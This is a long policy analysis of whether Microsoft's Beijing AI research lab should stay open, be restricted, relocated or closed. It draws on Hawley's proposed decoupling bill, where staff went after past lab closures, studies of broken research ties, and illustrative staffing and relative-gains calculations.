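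Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that Chinese labs used distillation to make up for their shortage of chips. Anthropic competes with those labs. Since September 2025 it has refused service to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. This makes distillation harder, but a developer can still hide its identity by using a foreign customer's account.

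### The case for closing one route

Critics can reply that other ways to steal are no reason to leave this one open. Microsoft would lose much less by closing its Beijing lab than companies would by blocking the other routes. Google would lose some of its best people if it stopped employing Chinese engineers in California, and an AI company has to let customers ask its models questions.

How much closing a Beijing lab would help depends on how well the company guards its secrets elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose a secret has a 30 percent chance of leaking each year by other routes, and sharing it with the lab adds an independent 5 percent chance. The combined risk is 33.5 percent, and closing the lab removes only about a tenth of it. If better security cut the risk from other routes to 5 percent, the combined risk would be 9.75 percent, and closing the lab would remove almost half.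 Closure therefore makes more sense for a company that has already secured its American offices.

A thief also gets different things from each route. Distillation copies how a model behaves but reveals little about how its developers trained it. Ding took documents, mostly about hardware. A cooperative researcher in a lab could explain why the team chose one training method and dropped another, which might be more useful to a Chinese developer than a copied model or hardware documents. The critics' reply is therefore fairly strong for a lab whose staff know how the parent's best models work.

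The concern about state access is much weaker for a lab whose staff cannot reach the company's most sensitive work. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft kept its researchers in China off the teams with early access to it. An intelligence officer who recruited one of them then could have learned about the lab's own projects, most of which were going to be published anyway, but very little about GPT-4. Isolating a lab this way protects sensitive work from legal orders, hacking and threats because the lab doesn't hold it.

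The same isolation makes the lab less useful to Microsoft. Suppose a team in Beijing finds a way for language models to use less memory. The team tests the method on an open-weight model from Alibaba and sends the results to Redmond, where engineers find that the method fails on Microsoft's best model. To fix it, the Beijing team needs to know how that model differs from Alibaba's. The engineers can't explain this without revealing part of what the isolation was meant to protect, but if they refuse, the work probably stops. Microsoft avoids this problem in Vancouver, where researchers can use OpenAI's systems freely.

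Chinese corporate customers can already use finished OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud, so the Chinese state would learn almost nothing new if the Beijing lab used them on the same terms. The trained parameters of an unreleased model are much more sensitive, because anyone who copies them has the whole model. Training code and records of failed experiments are also sensitive, but they lose value quickly. In April 2026, Lohn estimated that Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones, so many stolen methods would save a Chinese developer months rather than years.

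A lab that has only finished models, open-weight models and its own ideas can still do good research, and theft there would pose little risk to Microsoft. But the lab would work much like a university department that Microsoft pays for, and the company would gain less from owning it.

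## What would closing or moving the labs do?

A company that isolates its Beijing lab well enough to protect its secrets also loses much of the benefit of having one. Some critics conclude that American companies should close these labs or move them to another country. Either step would push researchers towards new employers, and the effect depends largely on who hires them.

### What Senator Hawley's bill would ban

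Hawley introduced his bill, S. 321, on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), he argued that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would eventually be used against the United States. He wanted to cut China off from American ingenuity and stop Americans from subsidising Chinese innovation.

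The proposed *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would forbid any "United States person" from intentionally doing AI research or development within China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It would also forbid such work anywhere in the world for or with an "entity of concern". This term covers every university, research lab and company organised under Chinese law, whether or not it has military ties or appears on a sanctions list.

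A Microsoft subsidiary registered in Beijing would count as both a United States person, because an American company controls it, and an entity of concern, because it is organised under Chinese law. The lab would have to stop its AI work in Beijing, and an engineer in Redmond could not work on a project with it. Microsoft's researchers in Tokyo could carry on, but they could no longer write AI papers with a professor at Tsinghua.

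The bill makes no exception for published research, so the ResNet team's work would have been illegal. Its definition of research includes training people in research techniques in the facilities where research is done, which seems to cover interns. The research ban also has no procedure for licences or waivers.

A court could fine an organisation up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million. Microsoft made $100 million in revenue about every four hours in 2023, so the other penalties would worry the company more. An offender would forfeit its federal contracts, licences and grants, and could not receive federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for three times the damage it had suffered.

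Hawley's summary mentions only American companies, but the ban would also apply to universities and individuals. A Chinese citizen with an American green card who teaches in Boston could break it by writing an AI paper with a former classmate at Tsinghua. The bill would add this offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law, for which the government can deport noncitizens.

The bill's timing would make relocation difficult. Its bans on importing and exporting AI technology would start 180 days after it became law, and its investment ban after a year. The research ban has no delay, so on a natural reading it would apply at once. That ban also forbids transferring information about AI research from China. Microsoft could still offer its Beijing staff jobs in Vancouver, but it would have to move their unpublished code and notes before the bill became law. It is unclear whether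 a researcher who moved later and described an unfinished project to new colleagues would break the ban.

### Objections to the bill and its prospects

Gupta and Reddie, who wrote the most detailed critique, point out that the bill defines AI to include any software that uses computation to determine outcomes or collect data, which is nearly all software. Microsoft's engineering centres in China would therefore have to stop much of their work too, though Hawley spoke only of AI.

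They also object to the ban on importing Chinese AI technology. Engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed code to PyTorch, the most popular free toolkit for building neural networks, and to NumPy, which many scientists use for calculations. American companies would have to find out which parts came from China, and Gupta and Reddie doubt that the government has enough staff to check.

Some of their other arguments are weaker. They report that 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author and 10 percent of Chinese AI papers have an American one, and infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. But both percentages count the same joint papers, so the difference shows only that China published nearly twice as many papers. A ban would still affect a larger share of American work than of Chinese work.

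The investment clause, which Gupta and Reddie also fear would end labs such as Microsoft's, is narrower than they suggest. It covers only Chinese entities that work on AI and also either assist military-civil fusion, help to develop surveillance or are implicated in human rights abuses. The research ban would stop the work of Microsoft's lab in any case.

Supporters of the labs add that American companies still own what the labs produce. This is true in law, but Microsoft's ownership of ResNet did not stop Google, Tesla or Megvii from using the idea.

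The bill has made no visible progress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists Hawley as the only sponsor and shows no amendments. In September 2026, Modern Action, a website that helps people contact Congress about bills, still listed the latest action as the referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced the bill. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, though Hawley can introduce it again.

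Later proposals in Congress have been narrower. In May 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. It would ban spending federal research money on work with organisations and people on US government blacklists. According to *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), the ban would cover joint papers, data sharing and staff exchanges, and would apply to private companies that receive such money. Agencies could grant waivers for important security, scientific or health reasons. The bill would barely affect Microsoft's Beijing lab, because Microsoft pays for it itself.

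The Treasury's proposal of October 2026 is a more immediate threat to the lab than either bill, because the Treasury must issue a final rule by March and needs no further vote in Congress. Lawmakers can also pressure Microsoft without passing a law. On 18 November, after reports that the company might sell ByteDance AI cloud services with access to OpenAI's models, the House Select Committee on China asked Microsoft for a briefing. Moolenaar noted Microsoft's contracts with the Pentagon and said that leading American companies should not be "playing both sides". The complaint was about sales, but Microsoft might give up its Beijing lab to protect its defence contracts.

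### Where people went after earlier closures

IBM, Google and Amazon have all closed AI labs in China, but there seems to be no public count of where their researchers went. The known careers are mostly those of senior people:

- **IBM:** Yonghua Lin, a former director of IBM Research China, is now vice-president and chief engineer of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to the speaker list of PyTorch Day China, a 2025 software conference. The Commerce Department put this academy on the Entity List in March 2025.
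- **Google:** Both leaders of the Beijing centre went to Stanford, but they left before Google closed it. One of them, Jia Li, went there to work on AI in healthcare.
- **Amazon:** Wang Minjie, the scientist who announced the closure in Shanghai, now directs the Shanghai Cross Innovation Lab of the University of Hong Kong (HKU).

Opponents of closure fear moves like Lin's. Lin was a Distinguished Engineer at IBM, a senior technical rank, and now brings that experience to a Chinese institute under American restrictions. But Lin might have left IBM anyway. The two Google leaders are weak evidence for the opposite view, since both had worked in America before they ran the Beijing centre.

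Wang's career is harder to count as a gain for either country. Wang took a doctorate at New York University, worked for Amazon in Shanghai and stayed in the city after the lab closed. Amazon lost a productive team. Wang credited the team with more than 100 papers, according to The Decoder's *AWS shuts its Shanghai AI lab*. TechNode's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI research lab amid US-China tensions* (2025) notes that the lab stayed small and never disclosed how many people it employed. Even a full list of its staff might therefore not be much of a guide to a larger lab.

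A company that closes a lab can protect its files but still lose its staff, as IBM did when it closed its development labs in China in 2024. Over a weekend in August, employees lost access to the company's internal network. On the Monday, American executives told them in a video or telephone meeting that IBM was moving some of its Chinese operations overseas. Feng reported in *IBM lay-offs at China R&D teams send shock waves* that the meeting was scheduled for half an hour but ended after three minutes, without questions.

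Locking staff out before telling them about a closure or move makes it harder for them to copy code before they leave. They still take their knowledge with them, and they are probably less willing to work for the company again. IBM moved the work and laid off more than 1,000 people. A company that wants its researchers to move with their projects would have to give them notice, which increases the risk of copying.

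### Microsoft's relocation offer

Microsoft tried a gentler approach in May 2024, when it offered AI and cloud staff in China posts in countries including the United States, Australia and Ireland, and gave them until 7 June to decide. Feng and Pan reported in the South China Morning Post, citing one person, that those who declined could stay with the team in China. The Wall Street Journal reported that 700 to 800 people received the offer, a figure repeated in TechCentral's *Microsoft asks China AI staff to move to other countries* (2024). Reuters later reported that Microsoft had made the offer to 1,000 top engineers that year, and that about a third accepted.

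The two figures could both be right, because the first dates from the week the offer became public and Microsoft may have asked more people later in the year. If a third of those asked accepted, about 230 to 330 people moved. Microsoft has confirmed the offer but not the numbers.

GZERO Media's *Is it time for US AI companies to leave China?* suggested the offer was a sign that Microsoft knew an American company might not be able to work on AI in China for much longer. But Microsoft made the offer mainly to engineers. The research lab was still advertising jobs in Beijing and Shanghai in September 2026, so the hiring freeze in China that Feng and Pan's source described in 2024 has either ended or never covered the lab.

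The acceptance rate of one-third is the best available guide to how many researchers would follow a lab abroad, but the actual share could be higher or lower. The engineers could refuse to move and keep their jobs. If Microsoft closed the lab, researchers who refused would have to find another employer, so more of them would probably agree to move. But well-known researchers have better offers in China than most cloud engineers do. Even among the engineers, many senior people left for Chinese employers instead of moving abroad, according to the Reuters report in The Standard.

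The Azure job cuts of June 2026 come closer to a forced choice. Microsoft ended the jobs and offered some of the staff a move to Canada. Feng reports that the others received severance based on their years of service, plus up to seven months' salary. Microsoft has not published how many people accepted the move, which would be very useful for predicting what would happen at the research lab.

### The labs outside China

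Microsoft Research Asia has also expanded outside China, opening labs in Vancouver, Tokyo (2024) and Singapore (2025) since the United States began restricting AI exports. The Vancouver lab is the clearest example of relocation. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was seeking visas to move some of its leading AI researchers there from Beijing, and that the move could affect 20 to 40 people. That would be 10 to 20 percent of a lab of 200.

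These sites let Microsoft move people without depending on American visas and hire new researchers in places where it can send its chips and most sensitive models. Singapore and Tokyo may appeal to someone who wants to be a few hours' flight from parents in China. As far as the reports show, Microsoft did not include either city in its 2024 offer to engineers.

The new labs are not yet a substitute for the one in Beijing. Beijing has Tsinghua and dozens of other universities whose students can work at the lab during their studies. An undergraduate there can take a bus to an internship in Zhongguancun, but would need a visa, a flight and somewhere to live to intern in Vancouver. Several of the lab's best-known former members started as interns, so losing easy access to these students would hurt Microsoft, though a critic who objects to the lab training future competitors would count it as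 a gain.

### What research on broken ties has found

No published study seems to have followed the staff of an American AI lab in China after the lab closed. The closest evidence comes from cases where governments cut scientists off from their colleagues abroad or drove them out of their jobs.

The most recent case is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and made many American scientists wary of Chinese partners. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) used a large database of papers to study Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. The average quality of their publications fell, and so did that of their co-authors. The decline was largest among the most productive researchers and those in fields that Americans dominated. Affected researchers also worked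 less with Americans and did more basic research.

This supports the idea that cutting ties can hold Chinese science back, but American research suffered too. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating links with China in 2018, American life scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than those with collaborators in other countries.

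Both studies concern academics who lost distant collaborators but kept their jobs. Closing a corporate lab would end its researchers' jobs and might scatter the team, but most of them would still be in Beijing, among many other AI researchers. Aghion and colleagues found that the worst-affected Chinese researchers worked in fields led by Americans. Americans led AI in 2015, but China's share of the best AI papers is much larger now.

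Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the effects of losing people and losing a workplace, using data on German and Austrian science departments from 1926 to 1980. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, from some departments, and Allied bombing destroyed buildings in others. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. Losing the same share of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

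If this result carries over to AI, closing a lab whose members stay in China would do little lasting harm to Chinese research. Moving them abroad would do more harm, though perhaps less than the dismissals did in Germany. The dismissed scientists included some of the best in the world, and German departments could not easily replace them, whereas China now produces large numbers of AI researchers.

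There is also evidence that the destination can gain. Many of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared American patents in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by Americans rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the newcomers attracted other researchers to their subjects. If a few dozen people from Beijing had a similar effect in Vancouver or Seattle, the destination would gain more than the papers they wrote themselves. But the émigrés had to leave Germany, and they brought knowledge that few Americans had, whereas researchers in Seattle already know the methods of a lab that publishes its results.

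### The best case for closure

Supporters of closure can accept that most of the lab's current staff would join Chinese employers and still argue that America would gain in the long run. If a lab of 200 stays open and replaces a tenth of its staff each year, about 20 people trained by Microsoft enter the Chinese job market annually. If it closes and a third of the staff move abroad, about 133 enter at once, as many as in almost seven years of ordinary departures. After that, the total from the open lab would be larger, and the gap would keep growing, faster if interns are counted.

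This calculation leaves out what the new recruits would otherwise do. Without Microsoft, most of the 20 people it hires each year would go straight to a Chinese company or university. They would have less American training but would start working for Chinese employers sooner. Closure helps only if recruits learn much more in a few years at Microsoft than they would in the same years at Alibaba or DeepSeek. That was very likely true in 2005 but is less likely now, especially since Microsoft denies its Beijing staff access to its best models.

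Another argument for closure is that a famous American lab in Beijing makes research under Chinese state supervision look normal and gives its managers a reason not to criticise the government. In 2010, democracy activists praised Google when it decided to leave China over censorship and hacking. Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that Google was overreacting. But Google's departure did not lead China to relax its censorship, and closing a research lab would attract far less attention than withdrawing a search engine.

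A more practical argument is that employing researchers in Beijing gives officials leverage over Microsoft, because they can threaten the researchers, their permits or the lab itself. Microsoft has worked hard to keep the government friendly. Reuters reported that Satya Nadella personally negotiated the release of a Chinese government edition of Windows with finance ministry officials. Alain Crozier described the company's relationship with the government as one of the deepest in the industry.

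Closing the lab would remove only part of this leverage, because Microsoft would still have engineers, offices and cloud customers in China. Microsoft has shut at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures there in the past five years, and Crozier said relations had never reached a crisis. If Beijing has tolerated these closures, it may have less leverage over Microsoft than critics fear. The argument about leverage would be stronger for a company such as Apple, which has much more to lose in China.

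### The best case against closure

Opponents reply that closure would let Chinese employers hire teams that already work together, which is otherwise hard to do. A rival gets only one person's skills when people leave one at a time, but closure would release whole groups on the same day. A company such as Alibaba could hire a group's leader and then the rest of the group. They would keep their shared tacit knowledge, such as who is good at what and which approaches they have already tried. Even without a closure, two of the researchers who wrote the ResNet paper ended up together at Megvii.

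A gradual reduction would lessen this danger. If Microsoft stopped hiring and a tenth of the remaining staff left each year, a lab of 200 would still have about 118 people after five years and 70 after ten. Chinese employers would gain the departing staff slowly, and many would know less about current work by the time they left. But the best researchers would probably leave first, since few want to stay in a shrinking lab, and Microsoft would spend years paying for a lab it had decided to give up.

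Closure is also hard to undo. Google decided to leave in 2010, announced a new AI centre in Beijing in 2017 and disbanded it two years later. Its return shows that a company can come back, but that money and a famous name do not quickly rebuild a lab. Microsoft Research Asia has had 28 years to form ties with universities and earn the trust of supervisors who send it students. A successor would have to compete with Chinese companies that hardly existed in 1998 for the same people, and graduates who remembered the closure might reasonably wonder how long the new lab would last.

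Closing the lab would be hard to undo, because Washington could repeal the law but could not bring back the staff. If it kept the lab open under restrictions, it could still close it later. This favours waiting only if the lab does little harm in the meantime, because whatever its researchers teach or reveal to Chinese competitors is just as hard to take back.

### How relocation compares

Relocation answers some objections to closure because the company keeps at least part of the team. The people who move take their tacit knowledge with them, can use Microsoft's best chips and models in their new lab, and are harder for Chinese officials to reach. They are also fairly likely to stay, as most of the researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's Carnegie Endowment (2025) study did. However, those researchers had chosen to go to America and had not been asked to leave a job at home.

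The main weakness of relocation is that many researchers refuse to move. If only a third go, as in 2024, relocation would resemble closure more than its name suggests. The company might also lose the senior researchers, who know most. They can't move as easily as young researchers without children, and Chinese officials are most likely to stop them at the border.

Microsoft could improve these odds by offering Tokyo or Singapore as well as Western cities, helping researchers' partners find work, and giving people a year or two to decide. It could also move whole groups, since researchers may be more willing to go if close colleagues are going too. A deadline backed by closure would persuade some undecided researchers to move, but it would also let Chinese recruiters know when to approach them.

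The order of events also matters. A company that moves volunteers first and leaves the rest of the lab open, as Microsoft has done, releases few people at once and can see how the new site performs. But the lab that remains in Beijing is smaller, has lost its most mobile researchers, and still has restricted access to the parent's technology. If a law like Hawley's then took effect without a transition period, the company would have to abandon that lab's unpublished work and the people who had stayed.

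## On what assumptions does each option come out ahead?

People who agree on the known facts about Microsoft Research Asia can still disagree about whether it should stay open. They may differ over how much a gain for China should count against a gain for the United States, or over what the researchers would do if the lab closed.

### Absolute and relative gains

A country makes an absolute gain when it ends up better off than before. It makes a relative gain when its position improves compared with a rival's, even if both are better off or both are worse off.

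Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing the lab would make the United States lose 10 points a year and China lose 15. Two people who accept these numbers could still disagree about whether to close it. One who cares only about absolute gains would keep the lab open to avoid the American loss, while one who cares only about relative gains would close it because China would lose more.

Most people care about both absolute gains and the difference between the countries. If America would lose *A* from closing the lab and China would lose *C*, a person who gives China's loss a weight of *k* would keep the lab open when *A* is greater than *k* × *C*. With *k* at 0 only absolute gains count, and with *k* at 1 only the difference counts. In the example, anyone whose *k* is below two-thirds would keep the lab open. A person who thinks a stronger Chinese army would do more harm than an equal American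 gain would do good has a *k* above 1.

The value of *C* depends on what would happen if the lab closed. If Chinese companies hired most of the staff and put them on similar work, China might lose only 3 points. Then even someone who set *k* at 1 would keep the lab open, since America would lose 10.

Senator Josh Hawley and the lab's defenders at ITIF disagree in roughly this way. Hawley's office presents his bill as a way of "ensuring American economic superiority". Balbontin, writing for ITIF, also regards competition for markets as largely zero-sum, but he wants American companies to stay in China because Chinese firms would fill any gap they left. Gupta and Reddie likewise fear that the bill would weaken American technical dominance. All of them want America to stay ahead, so they differ about *C* more than about *k*.

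The weight also depends on who the rival is. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder, told senators that America could live with an ally such as South Korea leading in computer chips, but that China is an adversary that wants to dominate advanced industries. He adds in *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2026) that most of the benefits of a country's basic research go to other countries. That is a reason to doubt the value of open basic research anywhere, whether in Seattle or Beijing.

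Political scientists debated a general version of this problem in the early 1990s. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) argued that relative gains are a serious obstacle to cooperation between two rivals but matter much less when there are more than two. The most advanced AI research is close to a contest between two countries, which supports the critics' case. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, while earlier work had mostly traced it to their preferences. If Powell is right, nobody needs a single *k* for everything a lab does. An American official might not care who gains from a better photo filter but care a great deal who gains from a better drone. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, by Grieco, Powell and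 Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the problem.

American administrations have disagreed about how much technology to withhold from China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). In December 2025, the Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. According to Lawfare, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that America keeps more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips. Sullivan and Sacks both wanted an advantage over China, but they expected Chinese companies to respond differently to a ban.

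Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, applies the same test to universities. Simon accepts that China benefits from American universities but finds that the United States benefits more, mainly because graduates stay. Of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, 83 percent were still in the United States in 2023. A lab in Beijing lacks this advantage because most of its staff never leave China. Simon's evidence therefore supports visas and relocation more than it supports keeping the lab where it is.

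Comparing the two countries' gains from the research also leaves out people who belong to neither side. A Uyghur whom the police track with facial recognition is worse off whichever country gains more.

### An illustrative lab of 200 people

For someone who wants fewer Microsoft-trained researchers in Chinese companies, the staffing figures can illustrate how long closure would take to achieve that goal. The example is not a forecast for Microsoft Research Asia.

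If a lab of 200 closes and a third of its staff relocate out of China, about 133 people enter the Chinese job market at once. If the lab instead stays open, refills its posts and loses 10 percent of its staff, or 20 people, a year, total departures pass 133 in the seventh year. At 17 percent, Microsoft's rate in China in the mid-2010s, they pass it in the fourth year.

Closure looks worse when measured in years worked for Chinese employers instead of the number of people who join them. After a closure, all 133 people could start immediately, while those leaving an open lab would start a few at a time. The open lab would take about 13 years to supply as many years of work at the lower departure rate, and about eight at the higher rate.

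The attrition and relocation figures both describe wider groups than the lab. The relocation figure may be the better guide, because the people offered relocation were mostly working on machine learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Feng and Pan cite.

Not everyone who leaves joins a Chinese employer. Kaiming He, for example, went to Facebook. If a quarter of the people who left an open lab went to employers outside China, but everyone a closure left behind stayed in China, the open lab would pass 133 in the ninth year instead of the seventh.

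The example also counts a senior researcher and a new trainee equally. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews research finding that companies gain know-how by hiring engineers from employers that have a lot of it, so where recruits come from may matter as well as how many there are. The count also gives no extra weight to whole teams, which a closure would release all at once.

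### Changing one assumption at a time

Which option comes out ahead depends partly on the share of staff who relocate. If the lab closes and nobody moves, 200 people enter the Chinese job market, and an open lab losing 20 people a year would take until the eleventh year to exceed that number. If two-thirds move, only 67 enter, and the open lab exceeds that in the fourth year. The relocation rate among senior researchers matters most, but Microsoft has not published it.

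**How much the lab's training adds.** The count so far leaves out the 20 people an open lab hires each year who would otherwise work for Chinese employers. If a researcher without Microsoft's training counts as 1 and one with it counts as 1 + *t*, the open lab adds only 20 × *t* a year to what Chinese employers would have had anyway. Closure gives them 133 × (1 + *t*) at once.

If the training doubles a researcher's value, *t* is 1 and closure comes out ahead after about 13 years. If it adds half, that takes 20 years, and if it adds a tenth, 73 years, which is longer than a career. These estimates are somewhat too long because some recruits would have gone abroad instead. But the case for closure still depends heavily on *t*, which nobody has measured.

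The strength of Chinese institutions suggests that *t* has fallen. Atkinson counts 21 Chinese universities and three American ones among the top 25 in the 2026 Nature Index, which ranks institutions by their papers in leading science journals. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update of its DeepSeek study found that 145 of 271 researchers with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. These 145 included ten of the 31 people who had worked on all seven of the company's main papers.

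The same update gives critics some support. The 80 researchers who had ever had an American affiliation were the most accomplished in the study, averaging 4,108 citations. But American institutions choose strong applicants, so this does not show how much the researchers learned there. In the original study, Zegart and Johnston found that 31 of the 49 researchers with American experience had spent just one year in the United States. A year may be enough to learn important methods, but it is unlikely to account for most of a researcher's career.

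**The lab's distance from the frontier.** A lab that works on Microsoft's best models would teach its staff more, hold more valuable secrets and be more useful to Microsoft. This raises the stakes, but it changes the decision only if *A* and *C* grow at different rates. *C* would probably grow faster at a company with weak security, and Lohn warns that many American AI developers are "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage. *A* would grow faster if Americans had few other ways to learn what Chinese researchers know. They may be losing those other ways. In a study of 1.4 million papers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the years since 2022 as a period of "strategic bifurcation" in AI research networks.

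**How well the restrictions work.** The lab in the earlier example is worth 10 points to America and 15 to China. If everyone obeyed a set of restrictions that prevented 80 percent of China's gain and reduced America's by 3 points through lost research, the lab would be worth 7 points to America and 3 to China, and even someone with *k* at 1 would keep it. If poor enforcement halved the effect on China's gain but America still lost 3 points, the lab would be worth 7 to America and 9 to China, and that person would close it.

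Strict restrictions can also drive recruits away. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* quotes a student who had heard a rumour that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing could not use the same cloud services as those in America. "If so, it makes more sense to go to Chinese companies right away," the student said. One student's reaction to a rumour is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Reuters' report of senior engineers leaving Microsoft.

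### The four options side by side

In this table, "data" means an entry rests on a recorded fact or published figure, though often one about a wider group than the lab. "Judgement" means it rests on reasoning about what would probably happen.

| | No new limits | Restricted operation | Relocation | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Talent** | Microsoft can employ people who will not emigrate (data); some later join rivals (data) | Same access, but fewer ambitious recruits (judgement) | About a third accepted in 2024 (data); seniors are less likely to go (judgement) | Most staff join Chinese employers (judgement) |
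| **Knowledge flows** | Anyone can read the papers (data); know-how moves both ways in unknown amounts (judgement) | Less know-how moves in either direction (judgement) | Staff in Vancouver can use OpenAI's systems (data); ties with Chinese universities weaken (judgement) | Know-how goes to new employers all at once (judgement) |
| **Military and surveillance use** | Lab staff wrote three papers with an army university in 2018 (data) | A ban can stop joint projects but not the use of published methods (judgement) | Local partnerships end; people who stay behind may join suppliers (judgement) | Same as relocation, with more people staying behind (judgement) |
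| **Security** | No publicly documented theft from the lab (data); Chinese law covers its staff and servers (data) | Low risk if staff cannot reach sensitive files (judgement) | Lower risk from Chinese officials (judgement), but theft also happens in America (data) | Removes the risk at the Beijing lab and leaves other routes open (judgement) |
| **Reversibility** | Washington can add limits later (judgement) | Easy to tighten or relax (judgement) | Hard to move people back (judgement) | Google's new Beijing centre lasted two years (data); rebuilding is slow (judgement) |

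The entries for relocation and closure are mostly judgements because no published study has followed a lab's staff after either. Not all the data in the first column are reassuring, but they describe an existing situation.

### What each option needs

Adding no new limits makes most sense for someone with a low *k* who trusts Microsoft to keep its voluntary restrictions. It can also appeal to someone with a high *k* who thinks Chinese companies would replace almost everything the lab provides. Both views offer little support for this option if Microsoft quietly gives the lab access to its best models, because they are judgments about a lab without that access.

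Restricted operation comes out ahead only if the harmful part of the work is small and easy to identify. Keeping Beijing staff away from unreleased models meets that condition fairly well, but a rule against research that might one day help the police does not, as ResNet showed. The public seems to like the idea of partial restrictions. In a Morning Consult poll that ITIF cites, 46 percent of Americans supported banning American companies' investment in China only for advanced technologies, while 12 percent supported a complete ban and 18 percent supported no ban. But the question was about investment, and it is unclear how many people would count a research lab as an advanced technology.

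Relocation depends on the researchers wanting to go, China letting them leave and the new country giving them visas. If all three happen, it does well for almost any value of *k*, because America keeps the people and China loses them. The researchers' consent is the hardest to get, and Washington has little control over it or over Chinese exit rules.

Closure comes out ahead only if *k* is high, the training effect is large and the benefit can wait. It gives Chinese employers the most people in the first years, and any benefit comes later, so the case for it depends on when AI will matter most. Someone who expects the contest with China to last for decades can accept an early loss, but someone who expects the next five years to decide it should be reluctant to release 133 trained researchers now, even if they distrust Microsoft's lab. Some critics want to close the lab because they think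 the race is urgent, but that urgency is also a reason to keep it open for now.
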